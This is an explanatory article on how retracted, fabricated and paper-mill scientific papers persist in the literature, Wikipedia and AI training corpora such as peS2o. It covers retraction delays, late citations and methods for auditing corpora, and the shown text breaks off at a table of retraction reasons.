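# Fraudulent and retracted science in AI training data

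## What retractions, paper mills and training corpora are

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text that include scientific papers. Some of these papers are unsound, meaning that nobody should rely on their findings. An author may have invented the data, bought the whole paper from a business that produces them, or made an honest mistake that invalidated the result. Journals retract some unsound papers, often years after publication, but a model can still learn their claims and repeat them to people who ask.

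In October 2026, *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) reported a test in which ChatGPT was asked whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT named one study as "the most directly relevant" and described it as peer-reviewed. Brian Wansink, formerly a food researcher at Cornell University, wrote the study with a co-author, and the journal retracted it in April 2017. ChatGPT did not mention the retraction. Human authors overlook such notices too, since 19 of the study's 94 citations came after the retraction. When asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a receptor on immune cells, regulates the immune response, ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper from the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* as the "one authoritative citation" to use. That journal had retracted the paper in July 2024 for falsified data.

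### Retractions and other notices

A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The cause may be misconduct or an honest error. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a recommended practice from the US National Information Standards Organization, defines the notice as a distinct publication, so the paper and its retraction are two separate documents in the literature. Ideally the paper's authors sign the notice. If they refuse or cannot, the editor may accept a retraction from another responsible person or issue it alone, according to ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors.

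A retracted paper usually stays online. ICMJE asks journals to keep retracted articles public, to mark the abstract, full text and PDF as retracted, and to link the article and the retraction notice to each other. A PDF that somebody downloaded before the retraction won't have that mark. Practice also varies on journals' own sites. NISO lists problematic practices by publishers, including giving the notice and the paper the same DOI (the permanent identifier databases use to tell documents apart) and deleting a paper's catalogue record instead of updating it. Software that looks up a paper by its DOI can then miss the retraction or confuse the two documents.

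A correction fixes an error without withdrawing the paper. ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control* reserves corrections for errors of fact that should have been apparent at the time of publication, and explicitly excludes matters of debate and evolving science. Under Elsevier's *Article Correction, Retraction and Removal Policy*, a journal retracts a paper when its errors affect the findings and are too extensive to correct.

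An expression of concern is a journal's notice that a paper is in doubt but not retracted. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which writes guidelines for journal editors, revised its advice on these notices in 2025. According to *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, an article from the news site Retraction Watch, an editor should publish one when the doubts are substantial and credible but the evidence does not yet settle whether to correct or retract, or when an investigation will take several months. The case can end with no change to the paper, with a correction or retraction, or with the doubts unresolved, in which case the notice may remain permanently. A filter that uses only a list of retractions will let through papers that have an expression of concern but no retraction.

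"Withdrawal" is the hardest of the terms to define. Elsevier uses it for articles in press, which are early versions put online before the final one. It deletes the article's web page and PDF and replaces them with a withdrawal notice. Removal is rarer, and means that the publisher takes down the full text but keeps the catalogue record. NISO's grounds for removal include court orders, personal privacy and risks to public health, and Cambridge University Press adds defamation. NISO warns that publishers use these words differently, so searching a corpus for "withdrawn" will return a mixture of cases.

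### What a paper mill sells

A paper mill is a business that sells fabricated or templated papers, or authorship on them, to researchers who need publications. Some mills copy an existing paper and run it through paraphrasing software to get it past plagiarism checks. In 2026, Novaator, the science desk of the Estonian broadcaster ERR, tried to buy authorship and secured it on a paper ready for publication for 800 US dollars. This took 20 days and a few WhatsApp messages, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026).

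The mills also corrupt peer review, for instance with fake reviewers. COPE's 2025 guidelines name paper mills as a form of fraud that warrants retraction, and tell journals to retract when nobody can verify who wrote a paper. Because one mill can place many papers, publishers sometimes retract hundreds or thousands at once. COPE wants each notice to state that the article belongs to a group affected by the same manipulation. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that these batches sometimes include papers by authors who had no part in the fraud, and COPE now advises editors to offer those authors a fresh review before the notices appear. A batch retraction is therefore strong evidence that the publishing process failed, but somewhat weaker evidence against any single result.

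### How many retractions there are

The Retraction Watch Database is the largest public list of retractions, and Crossref, the registry of article identifiers, now distributes it. It contains about 61,000 retractions from 2010 to 2025, and journals now retract about two papers per thousand each year. Daily Baltic reports these figures from Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology. Sokolov says the rate measures "cleanup", not how much problematic research is still in circulation.

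A paper is counted as retracted only after someone questions it, the journal investigates and an editor publishes a notice. If two journals have each published a hundred fabricated papers, and only one audits its back issues and retracts them all, that journal will have the worse retraction record, even though the other is more dangerous to a model trained on both.

*Bioengineered*, a Taylor & Francis journal, retracted 119 papers in October 2026 alone. The publisher was investigating suspected paper-mill activity and other problems at the journal, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science index, had put the journal on hold in 2024 and delisted it in May 2025, and the publisher suspended new submissions in July 2025. The October total reflects the pace of the investigation, and we can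 infer very little from it about how much fraud anyone committed that month or that year.

The stated reasons for retraction have the same limitation. Sokolov compiled nearly 15,000 retraction records in computer science and found direct misconduct over authorship in fewer than 2% of them. Given how easily Novaator bought its place on a paper, this low rate suggests that most sales go undetected. Sokolov argues that the rate is low because publishers can usually document only what they can prove, while the sales take place in private conversations and leave no clear trace in the paper.

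### Four groups of papers

Journals retract some papers for reasons unrelated to whether the findings are true, so the 61,000 can't be used even as a minimum count of false papers. People who write about "bad science" in training data tend not to distinguish four groups of papers that call for different treatment.

**Retracted, with false or unreliable findings.** The TIGIT paper belongs here because the journal retracted it for falsified data. BuzzFeed News' *Food Scientist Brian Wansink Is Getting Yet Another Paper Retracted* reported that a different journal retracted another of Wansink's papers, based on a survey of soy consumers, for "unreliable data". A paper can also belong here without fraud. The authors asked for the retraction of one experiment on food labels, set in a mock supermarket, after learning that some of the labels had been inaccurate. The US National Academies' *Corrections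 and Retractions* recommends that editors judge a paper's reliability separately from any investigation of misconduct, which has to weigh intent and blame. Someone cleaning a corpus needs only the judgement about reliability.

**Some papers are retracted for reasons that don't show their findings are false, so the findings may be true.** The editor and publisher retracted the soy-label paper that ChatGPT recommended because of "major overlap" with an article from 2000, according to the notice, *Retraction Statement* (2017). For that earlier article, *How soy labeling influences preference and taste*, Wansink, Park and colleagues (2000) gave people food that contained no soy. People who had seen soy mentioned on the package described the taste as grainier and less flavorful than those who had seen no soy label. In the notice, the editor and publisher neither dispute nor confirm that finding.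 Critics have raised concerns about at least 50 of Wansink's studies, so the claim remains open. ChatGPT's mistake was to present a retracted paper as trustworthy research without mentioning the retraction. The retraction doesn't show whether ChatGPT also told the user something false about soy.

Times Higher Education's *Research intelligence* describes an early COPE rule for cases where an author publishes the same article twice without permission. The second journal retracts the article, and the first issues only a notice of redundant publication. The finding stays in the literature in the first journal, so deleting the retracted copy from a corpus does not delete the claim. Similarly, a plagiarized result can be accurate if the original was.

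No list exists of **fabricated papers that have not yet been retracted**, and a filter built on retraction records leaves all of them in the corpus. They include most of the output of undetected paper mills. There are some leads, such as a known fraudulent paper by the same author. ICMJE tells editors that they cannot assume such an author's earlier work is valid, and that they may ask the author's institution to vouch for it. But a lead like this is only a reason to check a paper, and falls well short of proof that it is fabricated.

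**Some papers are honest but wrong.** A small study finds an effect by chance, or a method that was standard at the time turns out to be misleading. If the paper contains no factual error that someone should have caught at the time, ICMJE's rules don't require a correction. The journal will probably never issue a notice, and the result is corrected only in later papers. There is a good case for keeping these papers in a corpus, because training on both the old result and the studies that overturned it gives a model more information than training on neither. The risk is that the old result is better known than its refutation.

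### How a model learns from a corpus

A training corpus is the collection of text that a language model learns from. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the penalty smaller.

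Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "People who saw a soy label found the food grainy." If the model gives "grainy" a probability of 0.02, the penalty (using natural logarithms) is about 3.9. At a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.7. Training repeats this step over trillions of tokens, adjusting the model's weights to make the sentences in its corpus, and others like them, more probable. Developers then train the model further to behave as an assistant, but most of its factual knowledge comes from the earlier stage.

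That formula has no term for truth, so a fabricated sentence changes the weights just as a sound one does. The retraction notice is a separate, usually short document that may be missing from the corpus, while the claim can recur in the paper, in the articles that cite it and in press coverage. The weights also don't store papers as separate records marked with their retraction status. A model may have learned that journals retracted several of Wansink's papers, which was widely reported, and still not use that fact when answering a question about soy labels.

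The training cutoff is the date after which nothing new entered the corpus. A model with a June 2024 cutoff could have learned the TIGIT paper's claims but not of its retraction a month later. The soy-label paper was retracted more than five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the cutoff would not explain why ChatGPT or a later model missed that retraction. A late cutoff does not guarantee up-to-date copies, because a corpus assembled in 2026 can still contain a PDF saved in 2016.

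### Answers from the weights and answers from retrieval

A weights-only answer is one that a model gives from what it learned in training, without looking anything up. The model cannot check whether a journal has retracted a paper since training, and it reconstructs any reference from its weights.

Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question. A search engine or database finds matching pages, the chatbot's software gives their text to the model along with the question, and the model writes an answer from both. Retrieval can bring in a retraction notice that a journal published yesterday. But the search may find an unmarked copy of the paper on another website, the software may pass on only the abstract and drop the retraction label, or the model may omit the word "retracted" from its answer even when the text includes it.

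The remedies also differ. Cleaning the corpus can improve answers that come from the weights alone, but it doesn't stop a search from retrieving an unsound paper. Checking each paper's status when a question is asked protects answers that rely on retrieval, though the weights stay the same. McIntosh and Agrawal do not report whether ChatGPT searched the web before it recommended the soy-label paper, so their case cannot show whether the weights or the search was at fault. Repeating the test with search off and then on, and recording which setting produced each answer, would help distinguish the two.

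### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately adding material to training data to change how a model behaves. A paper mill that sells an invented study to a doctor who needs a promotion is not trying to do this, so when the study ends up in a training corpus, the contamination is accidental.

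## How long unsound papers stay in circulation

McIntosh and Agrawal report that the 2015 TIGIT paper that ChatGPT recommended had 529 citations by October 2026, 60 of which came after its retraction in July 2024. The other 469 citing works appeared before there was a retraction notice to consult. For about nine years, a developer who checked every paper against a list of retractions would have kept this one.

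### From first doubts to retraction

Doubts about a paper can become public well before a journal retracts it, and sometimes the journal never retracts it. Readers may post criticism on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, or the journal may issue a correction or an expression of concern. *The retraction ledger of a discredited science lab* (Piccin, 2026) gives the dates of these signals for 45 publications by Brian Wansink, the food researcher who co-wrote the soy-label study.

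Journals had retracted 17 of the 45 papers by September 2026. The other 28 carried only a correction, an expression of concern or a misconduct flag on PubPeer, so a filter that removes only retracted papers would keep them. The 45 papers had 3,025 citations in total, and about a quarter of these (739) came after the first public signal about the cited paper. Some of those later citations may have been critical, and a correction is a much weaker signal than a retraction. The flagged papers also supported one another, with 54 citations among them.

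*Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) reports a mean delay of 918 days, or about two and a half years, between publication and retraction for 15,461 retracted articles published between 2012 and 2021. The longest delay was almost twelve years. The true mean is probably longer, because the sample includes retractions only up to 2024. A 2021 paper retracted in 2028, for example, would be missing from the average.

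Publishers differ greatly in how long they take to retract papers. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) measures this delay for 46,087 retractions, using Retraction Watch Database records from 1997 to early 2026.

| Publisher | Retractions | Median days from publication to retraction |
|---|---:|---:|
| IEEE | 10,094 | 41 |
| ACM | 354 | 189 |
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 480 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 558 |
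| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 643 |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 651 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 758 |
| SAGE | 1,217 | 818 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 940 |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 1,568 |

IEEE, an engineering society, accounts for more than a fifth of these retractions, and almost all of its retracted papers come from conferences. Any average that includes IEEE will make retraction look much faster than it is in medicine. Most IEEE retraction notices give little or no reason, so it's hard to tell what went wrong with the papers. PLoS has a median delay of 4.3 years, but its editors aren't necessarily slow to respond to complaints. The delay is counted from publication, so a publisher that investigates old papers will have a long one.

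The delay before retraction also varies with the reason for it. *Two Decades of Scientific Misconduct in India* (2024) gives a mean delay for retracted papers from India of 21.5 months when the reason was fake peer review and 38.9 months when it was a problem with data integrity. Public attention may shorten the delay. The mean was only eight months for the retracted COVID-19 papers in *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research* (2024). But the oldest of those papers were about four years old at the time, so the sample could not include the very long delays that raise the average elsewhere.

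### Paper-mill output and retractions

For paper-mill papers, the closest figure is Hindawi's median of 480 days from publication to retraction. Hindawi's retractions rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, after Wiley bought the company. Oppenlaender considers the timing and the stated reasons consistent with a clean-up of paper-mill output. Hindawi retracted papers faster than most of the other publishers, probably because an editor who finds that someone has manipulated the peer review of a whole special issue can retract its papers together. A single paper with invented data usually needs a separate investigation.

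The 480-day figure covers only papers that a publisher caught. *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* reports that by March 2021 the image-fraud investigator Elisabeth Bik and others had listed more than 1,300 papers they suspected came from paper mills, and that journals had retracted 370 of them. No average delay includes the more than 900 remaining papers, however long they stay in the literature.

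In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) counted 246 retractions of paper-mill papers in 2020 and 6,782 in 2023, a 28-fold increase. Mohasel Arjomandi also followed biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023 that had no retraction notice at the end of September 2023. Over roughly the next three years, journals retracted 3,141 of them for paper-mill reasons, nearly nine-tenths in the first four months and only 418 after January 2024. The clean-up had passed its peak, but there is no reason to think that the mills stopped selling at the same time, so the rise in retractions should not be read as the mills' growth rate.

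Estimates of paper mills' actual output are rough, but much higher than the number of retractions. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers* cites estimates of hundreds of thousands of fake publications a year and says generative AI is making the number grow faster. Across all kinds of retraction, 13,210 papers received their first notice in 2023, more than in any earlier year. Even if only 200,000 fake papers are published a year, the 6,782 paper-mill retractions in 2023 equal about 3% of one year's output.

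*A call for research to address the threat of paper mills*, by members of a working group on paper mills, repeats an estimate that mills produced between 2% and 46% of the manuscripts journals received from 2019 to 2021. The estimate is very uncertain, and it covers submissions, many of which journals reject. Singer (2025) argues in *Confronting the inevitable* that AI that generates text has made fake papers almost free to produce, while peer review remains expensive. If Singer is right, the number of fake papers can grow faster than journals can investigate them, although the estimates are too imprecise to quantify the difference.

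### Citations after retraction

Retraction reduces citations. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with papers from the same journals and years that had not been retracted. In each of the five years before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. They received 0.66 times as many in the first year after retraction and 0.47 times as many in the second, which was still about two citations each.

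*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) measured how common these late citations are. Gracia drew 400 papers at random from 52,975 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier, and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, an open index of research and its citations. Of these, 212 (53%, 95% confidence interval 48 to 58%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. An article published a month after a retraction was probably written before it, and the one-year gap helps exclude such cases.

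The 397 papers received 2,210 of these late citations, a mean of 5.6 each, but the median was only 1. One paper received 637 of the citations, and without it the mean falls to about 4.0. Most retracted papers therefore receive few late citations, but a few receive many. Those few probably matter most for a language model, because the same claim can appear in hundreds of its training documents.

A late citation does less harm if it mentions the retraction, but citations rarely do. Mohasel Arjomandi cites a 2021 study by Hsiao and Schneider of articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. It found that only 5.4% of the passages that cited a retracted paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction. In a 2020 study of one fraudulent trial report, Schneider and colleagues found that 96% of the later citations they analysed did not mention the retraction.

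Gracia also tried to find out how later authors used the retracted papers by having an AI model read a sample of 32 citations. The model could confirm only 24, mainly because publishers' websites blocked it. Gracia had set a minimum of 28 in advance. None of the 24 confirmed citations mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the paper's results. Gracia presents these as individual cases and not as a measurement, which seems right because too few citations were confirmed, though they agree with the larger studies.

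Articles that cite a retracted paper are usually not retracted themselves, so a developer can delete every retracted paper from a training corpus and still leave in hundreds of articles that repeat a retracted result as established fact.

### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a common source of training text, and its editors often take years to update a page after a paper it cites is retracted, though they can do so the same day. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traced 833 retracted papers through the revision histories of 900 English Wikipedia pages, covering 1,181 citations in total.

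Shi and colleagues examined 1,181 Wikipedia citations of retracted papers. In 336 cases, the page mentioned the retraction from the moment an editor added the citation. In 608, the citation was already there when the journal retracted the paper, and in 237 an editor added it after the retraction without any warning in the text. They class the last two groups, 845 citations or 71.6% of the total, as problematic. By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 and added a visible warning to another 103. The remaining 278, about a third, still had no correction.

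Wikipedia citations of retracted papers took a median of 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years, to correct, counted from the retraction or from when the citation was added, whichever came later. Editors were fastest in the physical sciences, with a median of 228 days, compared with 1,846 days in the health sciences and 2,720 days in the life sciences. The delay in health is a particular concern because retracted health papers are also overrepresented on Wikipedia. In a separate comparison, Wikipedia cited 2.2% of retracted health sciences papers and 0.64% of health sciences papers with no retraction.

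Papers with more academic citations tended to stay uncorrected on Wikipedia for longer, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a well-known source. Journals were also slow, retracting papers a median of 5.3 years after publication. Medians don't add up exactly, but a typical paper in this sample was probably about nine years old before Wikipedia stopped presenting it as a normal source.

Shi and colleagues count a correction only if a reader of the main text would notice it. That excludes most warnings from RetractionBot, a program that flags retracted papers on Wikipedia, mainly in the reference section. Editors corrected citations at a higher rate once the bot had flagged them, so its warnings seem to help. But removing the reference lists from Wikipedia pages before training also removes most of the warnings.

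The researchers detected removed citations by searching each page's history for the paper's title and DOI. They therefore counted a case as corrected even if an editor deleted the reference but left the sentence it supported, from which a model can still learn the claim.

### Patents, guidelines and policy documents

Documents outside the journals also cite unsound papers. The Pharmakon Neuroscience Network was a scheme for selling authorship that presented itself as a group of scientists. Retraction Watch reported on it in August 2022. *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research as a case for funder due diligence* (McIntosh, 2026) examined nearly 2,000 publications in a dataset built around the network. Patents cited 480 of them, policy documents cited 57 and clinical guidelines cited 12. Of the 278 authors McIntosh traced after the network's exposure, more than 90% continued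 to publish and 23% had a link to a grant.

It isn't clear how closely all the publications in these counts are tied to the network. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes them as papers on which at least one co-author lists the network as an affiliation. But McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre (2026), in *Beyond Retractions*, searched the full text of the literature for "Pharmakon Neuroscience" in January 2026 and found only 140 documents, 120 of which they kept for analysis.

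This may be because the larger dataset includes other papers by the network's authors. In that case, some of the nearly 2,000 papers could be sound, and it would be wrong to conclude that patents cite 480 fabricated papers. Patents and guidelines can also cite a paper without relying on its result.

The smaller set is a clearer case, although a bought authorship does not by itself show that a paper's findings are false. The 120 publications include 117 articles in 56 journals that McIntosh and colleagues describe as established. Half of the publications had more than about 40 citations. By late 2025, more than three years after the exposure, publishers had retracted only three publications linked to the network. The rest had no retraction or other editorial notice in the databases the researchers checked. A developer who filtered a corpus against the Retraction Watch Database at that time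 would have kept nearly all of the 120 publications.

### How many unflagged papers a training cutoff leaves

These delays make it possible to estimate how many papers are already in the literature, and will one day be retracted, but carry no retraction notice at a model's training cutoff. If the yearly numbers are steady, the calculation is simple:

unflagged stock = papers published each year that journals will later retract × mean delay in years

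Suppose, for illustration, that journals will eventually retract 1,000 of the papers published each year, and that each retraction comes exactly three years after publication. At a training data cutoff of 31 December 2025, the 3,000 such papers published from 2023 through 2025 would still be unflagged.

The delays don't have to be equal. If half the papers wait one year and half wait five, the mean is still three years, and the stock is 500 × 1 + 500 × 5 = 3,000. In general, suppose λ papers a year are destined for retraction and D is the delay. Such a paper published t years ago is still unflagged with probability P(D > t), so adding up λ × P(D > t) over all t gives a stock of λ times the mean of D. The median can't replace the mean in this formula, because a few very long delays add a lot to the stock while barely changing the median.

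A later training cutoff lets the developer identify papers that journals have retracted in the meantime, but newly published unsound papers replace them, so the total number of unsound papers doesn't shrink.

The measured mean delay between publication and retraction is 918 days, or 2.51 years. Nobody can know how many of the papers published this year will eventually be retracted, so the number of retractions per year serves as a substitute. The Retraction Watch Database lists roughly 61,000 retractions from 2010 to 2025, an average of about 3,800 a year, with a record 13,210 in 2023.

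| Inputs | Papers per year | Mean delay (years) | Unflagged stock |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Illustrative | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 |
| Average retractions, 2010 to 2025 | about 3,800 | 2.51 | about 9,600 |
| Retractions in 2023 | 13,210 | 2.51 | about 33,200 |

The figure based on 2023 probably overestimates the number of papers awaiting retraction, because publishers were clearing a backlog that year. In Mohasel Arjomandi's data, 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023 had no retraction notice on 31 January 2024, and journals had retracted 4,323 of them by the end of October 2026. Biomedical papers make up roughly half of the retracted papers in that data, so the total for all fields would be perhaps 8,000 or 9,000, close to the 9,600 in the table. Starting the count four months earlier, before the wave of retractions in late 2023, gives 7,578 biomedical papers. When publishers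 retract in bulk, the number of papers awaiting retraction can therefore change a great deal with the cutoff date.

The 4,323 papers are a small share of the literature, about one in 2,400 of those Mohasel Arjomandi followed. Any one corpus will contain only some of them, since Gracia searched for retracted papers in peS2o, a public corpus of scientific papers, and found only about a third.

The figure of 9,600 is a lower bound on the total number of unflagged unsound papers, and probably a very low one. The average delay leaves out retractions that haven't happened yet, so the real mean is longer than 2.51 years. If the mills' output is growing, this year's retractions also understate the current inflow, because most of them concern papers from earlier years, when the mills produced fewer. The estimate should be lowered somewhat, though, because journals also retract duplicates and other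 papers whose findings may be sound.

All of these adjustments are minor compared with the formula's omission of papers that no journal will ever retract. Those papers have no retraction delay to average and don't appear in any count of retractions. If estimates of hundreds of thousands of fake publications a year are even roughly right, a single year adds many times more unsound papers than the whole stock in the table.

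## Counting retracted papers in a training corpus

Auditors count the retracted papers in a training corpus by comparing its documents with a list of retractions. Gracia did this for peS2o in October 2026 and estimated that it contains about 12,200 papers that journals had retracted before the corpus's cutoff. Gracia knew of no earlier count for a named training corpus, and there seems to have been none since.

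### How retracted papers enter a corpus

Retracted papers enter training corpora most directly through open archives. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), which documents an early public training corpus, lists PubMed Central, PubMed abstracts, arXiv, Wikipedia and a web crawl as separate components. arXiv is a server for preprints, which are papers that authors post themselves, often before peer review. A retracted biomedical paper could appear in this corpus as full text, as an abstract and as a copy on a website.

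A paywalled paper's main claim can still enter a training corpus through its abstract. The developers of Galactica, a language model for science, used abstracts where the full text was not open access. *Galactica* (2022) reports a corpus of 48 million papers and abstracts, including 21 million PubMed abstracts and about 152,000 preprints from the biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv. The developers excluded papers from journals with a low impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. That filter would not catch a fraudulent paper in a leading journal, such as the TIGIT paper that ChatGPT recommended. Preprints are also a problem because each has its own identifier, so a preprint can stay online without a warning after a journal retracts its version.

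Developers also reuse collections that others have assembled. *S2ORC* (2019) describes a research corpus that includes the full text of papers from arXiv, PubMed Central and other recognised open-access sources. The Allen Institute for AI filtered a later version of S2ORC, added titles and abstracts from the search engine Semantic Scholar, and released the result as peS2o. *Dolma* (2024) states that its developers used peS2o "as-is". If nobody checks for retractions when building the first collection, later users also get the retracted papers unless they check for themselves.

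The institute has since replaced peS2o with PDFs from its own web crawl. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the crawl, which ended in December 2024, found 238 million PDFs, mainly by searching academic sites and paper repositories. The developers kept 108 million after removing non-English text, spam, near-duplicates, private personal data and documents made up largely of tables or numbers. None of these filters checks for retraction. The PDFs supply 13.6% of the tokens in the training mix, which other developers still use. *SwaFlow* (2026), published in November, describes language models trained on it.

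A crawler that collects PDFs from repositories will often get unmarked copies of retracted papers. Bordignon (2025), in *Moving Open Repositories out of the Blind Spot*, looked up 24,430 retracted or corrected publications and found copies of 7,560 of them in 369 repositories. Bordignon then checked 141 such publications by hand in HAL, a large French repository. For 128 of them (91%), neither the web page nor any PDF there mentioned the retraction or correction. Removing near-duplicates may make the problem worse by discarding a marked copy and keeping an unmarked one, since a retraction stamp leaves nearly all of a paper's text unchanged. The *Olmo 3* developers, for example, treated PDFs that were at least 75% similar as duplicates.

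Review articles, later papers that cite a study, press releases and encyclopedia pages repeat its claims without being copies of it. Journalists who cover a study rarely cover its retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. The Wikipedia text in the Olmo 3 mix dates from March 2023, so it lacks any later corrections. Shi and colleagues found that such corrections took a median of 3.7 years, so some pages in that snapshot probably still presented retracted papers as normal sources.

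### Getting a list of retractions

The Retraction Watch Database is available as a single spreadsheet, which Retraction Watch updates every working day. Each row gives a paper's title, publication date and identifiers, along with the notice's date, type and stated reasons. Crossref's documentation for the file, *Retraction Watch*, lists four types of notice: retraction, correction, expression of concern and reinstatement. An auditor who counts every row will count some papers that no journal has retracted. Nor can an auditor reliably count corrections or expressions of concern from the file, because it covers them less completely than retractions.

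If a paper has no DOI, the DOI field may be blank or contain "unavailable", and a missing PubMed number may appear as 0. Software that treats these entries as real identifiers will match unrelated papers to each other. The auditor should also save a dated copy of the file. In its *Ticket of the month* (2024), Crossref warns that the file itself has no earlier versions to download, and recommends copying the whole repository and updating the copy daily to track changes. Crossref warns that its older service for the same data, which still exists, is out of date.

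An auditor who uses only the Retraction Watch Database will undercount retracted papers, because publishers also report retractions directly to Crossref, and some of these are missing from the database. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) started with the database's 67,264 records and kept the 23,647 for papers published since 2013 that had a PubMed number. It then added 6,045 records from PubMed and 20,044 from Crossref, which left 43,261 retracted papers after duplicates were removed. The increase doesn't measure how many retractions the database misses, because some of the added papers may have been in it all along without a PubMed number, and the researchers had retraction notices for only 16,663 of the 43,261.

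In the database as it stood on 24 October 2026, Gracia found 38,422 papers that had been retracted before December 2022 and had a unique title of at least 30 characters. Gracia audited v2 of peS2o, which has a cutoff of 3 January 2023, so in principle its developers could have identified all of these papers as retracted when they built it.

The date limit also excludes from the count every paper in peS2o that journals have retracted since. If peS2o contains about a third of the 13,210 papers first retracted in 2023, as it does of the earlier ones, that year alone would add as many as 4,200 papers. The actual number would be somewhat lower because some appeared too late to be in the corpus. peS2o certainly contains some papers that were retracted later. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) used the Retraction Watch Database to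 find papers in Dolma that they describe as retracted after 2024. They kept 91 for a test of unlearning, but because they selected these for an experiment, the figure doesn't show how many more Dolma contains.

### Matching the list to the corpus

A shared identifier is the safest way to match a retraction to a document. peS2o has no DOI field, but it gives each document's Semantic Scholar ID. Soldaini and Lo (2023) note that anyone can use this ID to retrieve the document's metadata. An auditor could get the DOI this way for most journal articles. Gracia instead matched papers by title and year, and found 12,651.

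Matching by title is simpler, but misses papers for several reasons:

- Gracia's rule leaves out papers with short titles, such as "Editorial", and titles that several papers share, since a match would prove little.
- Titles change between versions. Authors often rename a preprint before publication, and a translated title won't match the original.
- Publication years differ. A paper may appear online in December and in print the next year, and the date in peS2o is only a best guess.
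- Publishers and repositories add labels to titles. In HAL, Bordignon found "retracted" or its French equivalent at either the beginning or the end. Labels can also mislead: *Dataset on tracking the data quality landscape of retracted papers*, which covers 925 publications, distinguishes "retracted article", which marks a paper, from "removal notice", which marks the notice.

If the auditor does not strip retraction labels before matching, the search will miss the copies that carry them. This lowers the count and makes the corpus look less well labelled than it is.

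### Checking the matches and correcting the count

Some matches will be wrong, so the auditor draws a random sample and compares each corpus document with the retracted paper. Gracia checked 150 matches and judged 145 correct, a precision of 96.7%. Applied to all the matches, this gives

12,651 × 145/150 ≈ 12,229 papers.

With only 150 checks, the true precision could plausibly be between 92.4% and 98.6%, which puts the count between 11,694 and 12,470, or 32% of the papers Gracia searched for. The share was 48% in health and biology (about 8,831 of 18,553 papers) and about 17% across all other fields. Much of the difference is probably due to PubMed and PubMed Central, which make biomedical text unusually easy to collect.

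This correction removes false matches but doesn't add the papers that the search missed. A full correction would be

papers in the corpus = matches × precision ÷ recall,

where recall is the share of the retracted papers actually in the corpus that the search finds. Gracia did not measure recall for this search, so the estimate of 12,229 in effect assumes that it was perfect. If the search found only 90% of the papers, the count would be about 13,600. An auditor can estimate recall by looking up a few hundred retracted papers by DOI and seeing how many of those in the corpus the title search also finds.

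Gracia reports that about 3% of matches lead to another publication of the same work, which is also roughly the share of matches judged wrong. These other publications may well make the same claims as the retracted papers, so the uncorrected count of 12,651 may be more useful to someone who wants to know what a model could have learned.

peS2o v2 contains 38,972,211 documents, so the 12,229 papers make up 0.031% of it, or about one document in 3,190. This is a very small share, but it averages over the whole of science. A question about one immune receptor or one food label draws on far fewer documents, and a retracted paper may be one of the most cited among them. About 79% of the documents in peS2o v2 are only a title and an abstract, and Gracia does not report how many of the retracted papers are there in full. An abstract is usually enough to teach the paper's main finding, though not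 the methods that might make an expert suspicious.

### Searching for any mention of the retraction

The last step is to search the corpus for any sign that a journal retracted the paper, such as a label in the title, a stamp that survived in the text, or a retraction notice as a separate document. For 115 of the 145 correctly matched papers (79%, with a margin of 72 to 85%), Gracia found no mention of the retraction in peS2o. Scaled up, that is about 9,700 papers.

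Soldaini and Lo probably removed many retraction notices from peS2o by requiring at least 500 words for a full paper and at least 50 for an abstract. A typical retraction notice is a paragraph or two with no abstract, so it would meet neither requirement even if Semantic Scholar had it. Many corpora have similar minimum lengths because very short documents are often junk. A developer who wants to keep retraction notices would have to exempt them.

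The 79% applies to peS2o alone. A model trained on Dolma also learns from Wikipedia and web pages, where news stories may report a well-known retraction. For the other 21% of papers, a mention of the retraction in the corpus doesn't guarantee that a model associates it with the paper's claim.

Gracia also tried to count the papers in peS2o that cite a retracted paper after its retraction. This failed because Soldaini and Lo had removed the reference lists. Only three of the 3,001 papers checked had one. Gracia instead measured post-retraction citations in OpenAlex, but that index does not show which of the citing papers are in the corpus. An auditor could find out by matching the citing papers' identifiers from OpenAlex to the corpus, in the same way as for the retracted papers.

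### Reasons for the retractions

Gracia sorted the 12,651 matches by the retraction reasons listed in the Retraction Watch Database. This extra calculation, done after the main results, includes the few false matches.

| Stated reason | Share of matches |
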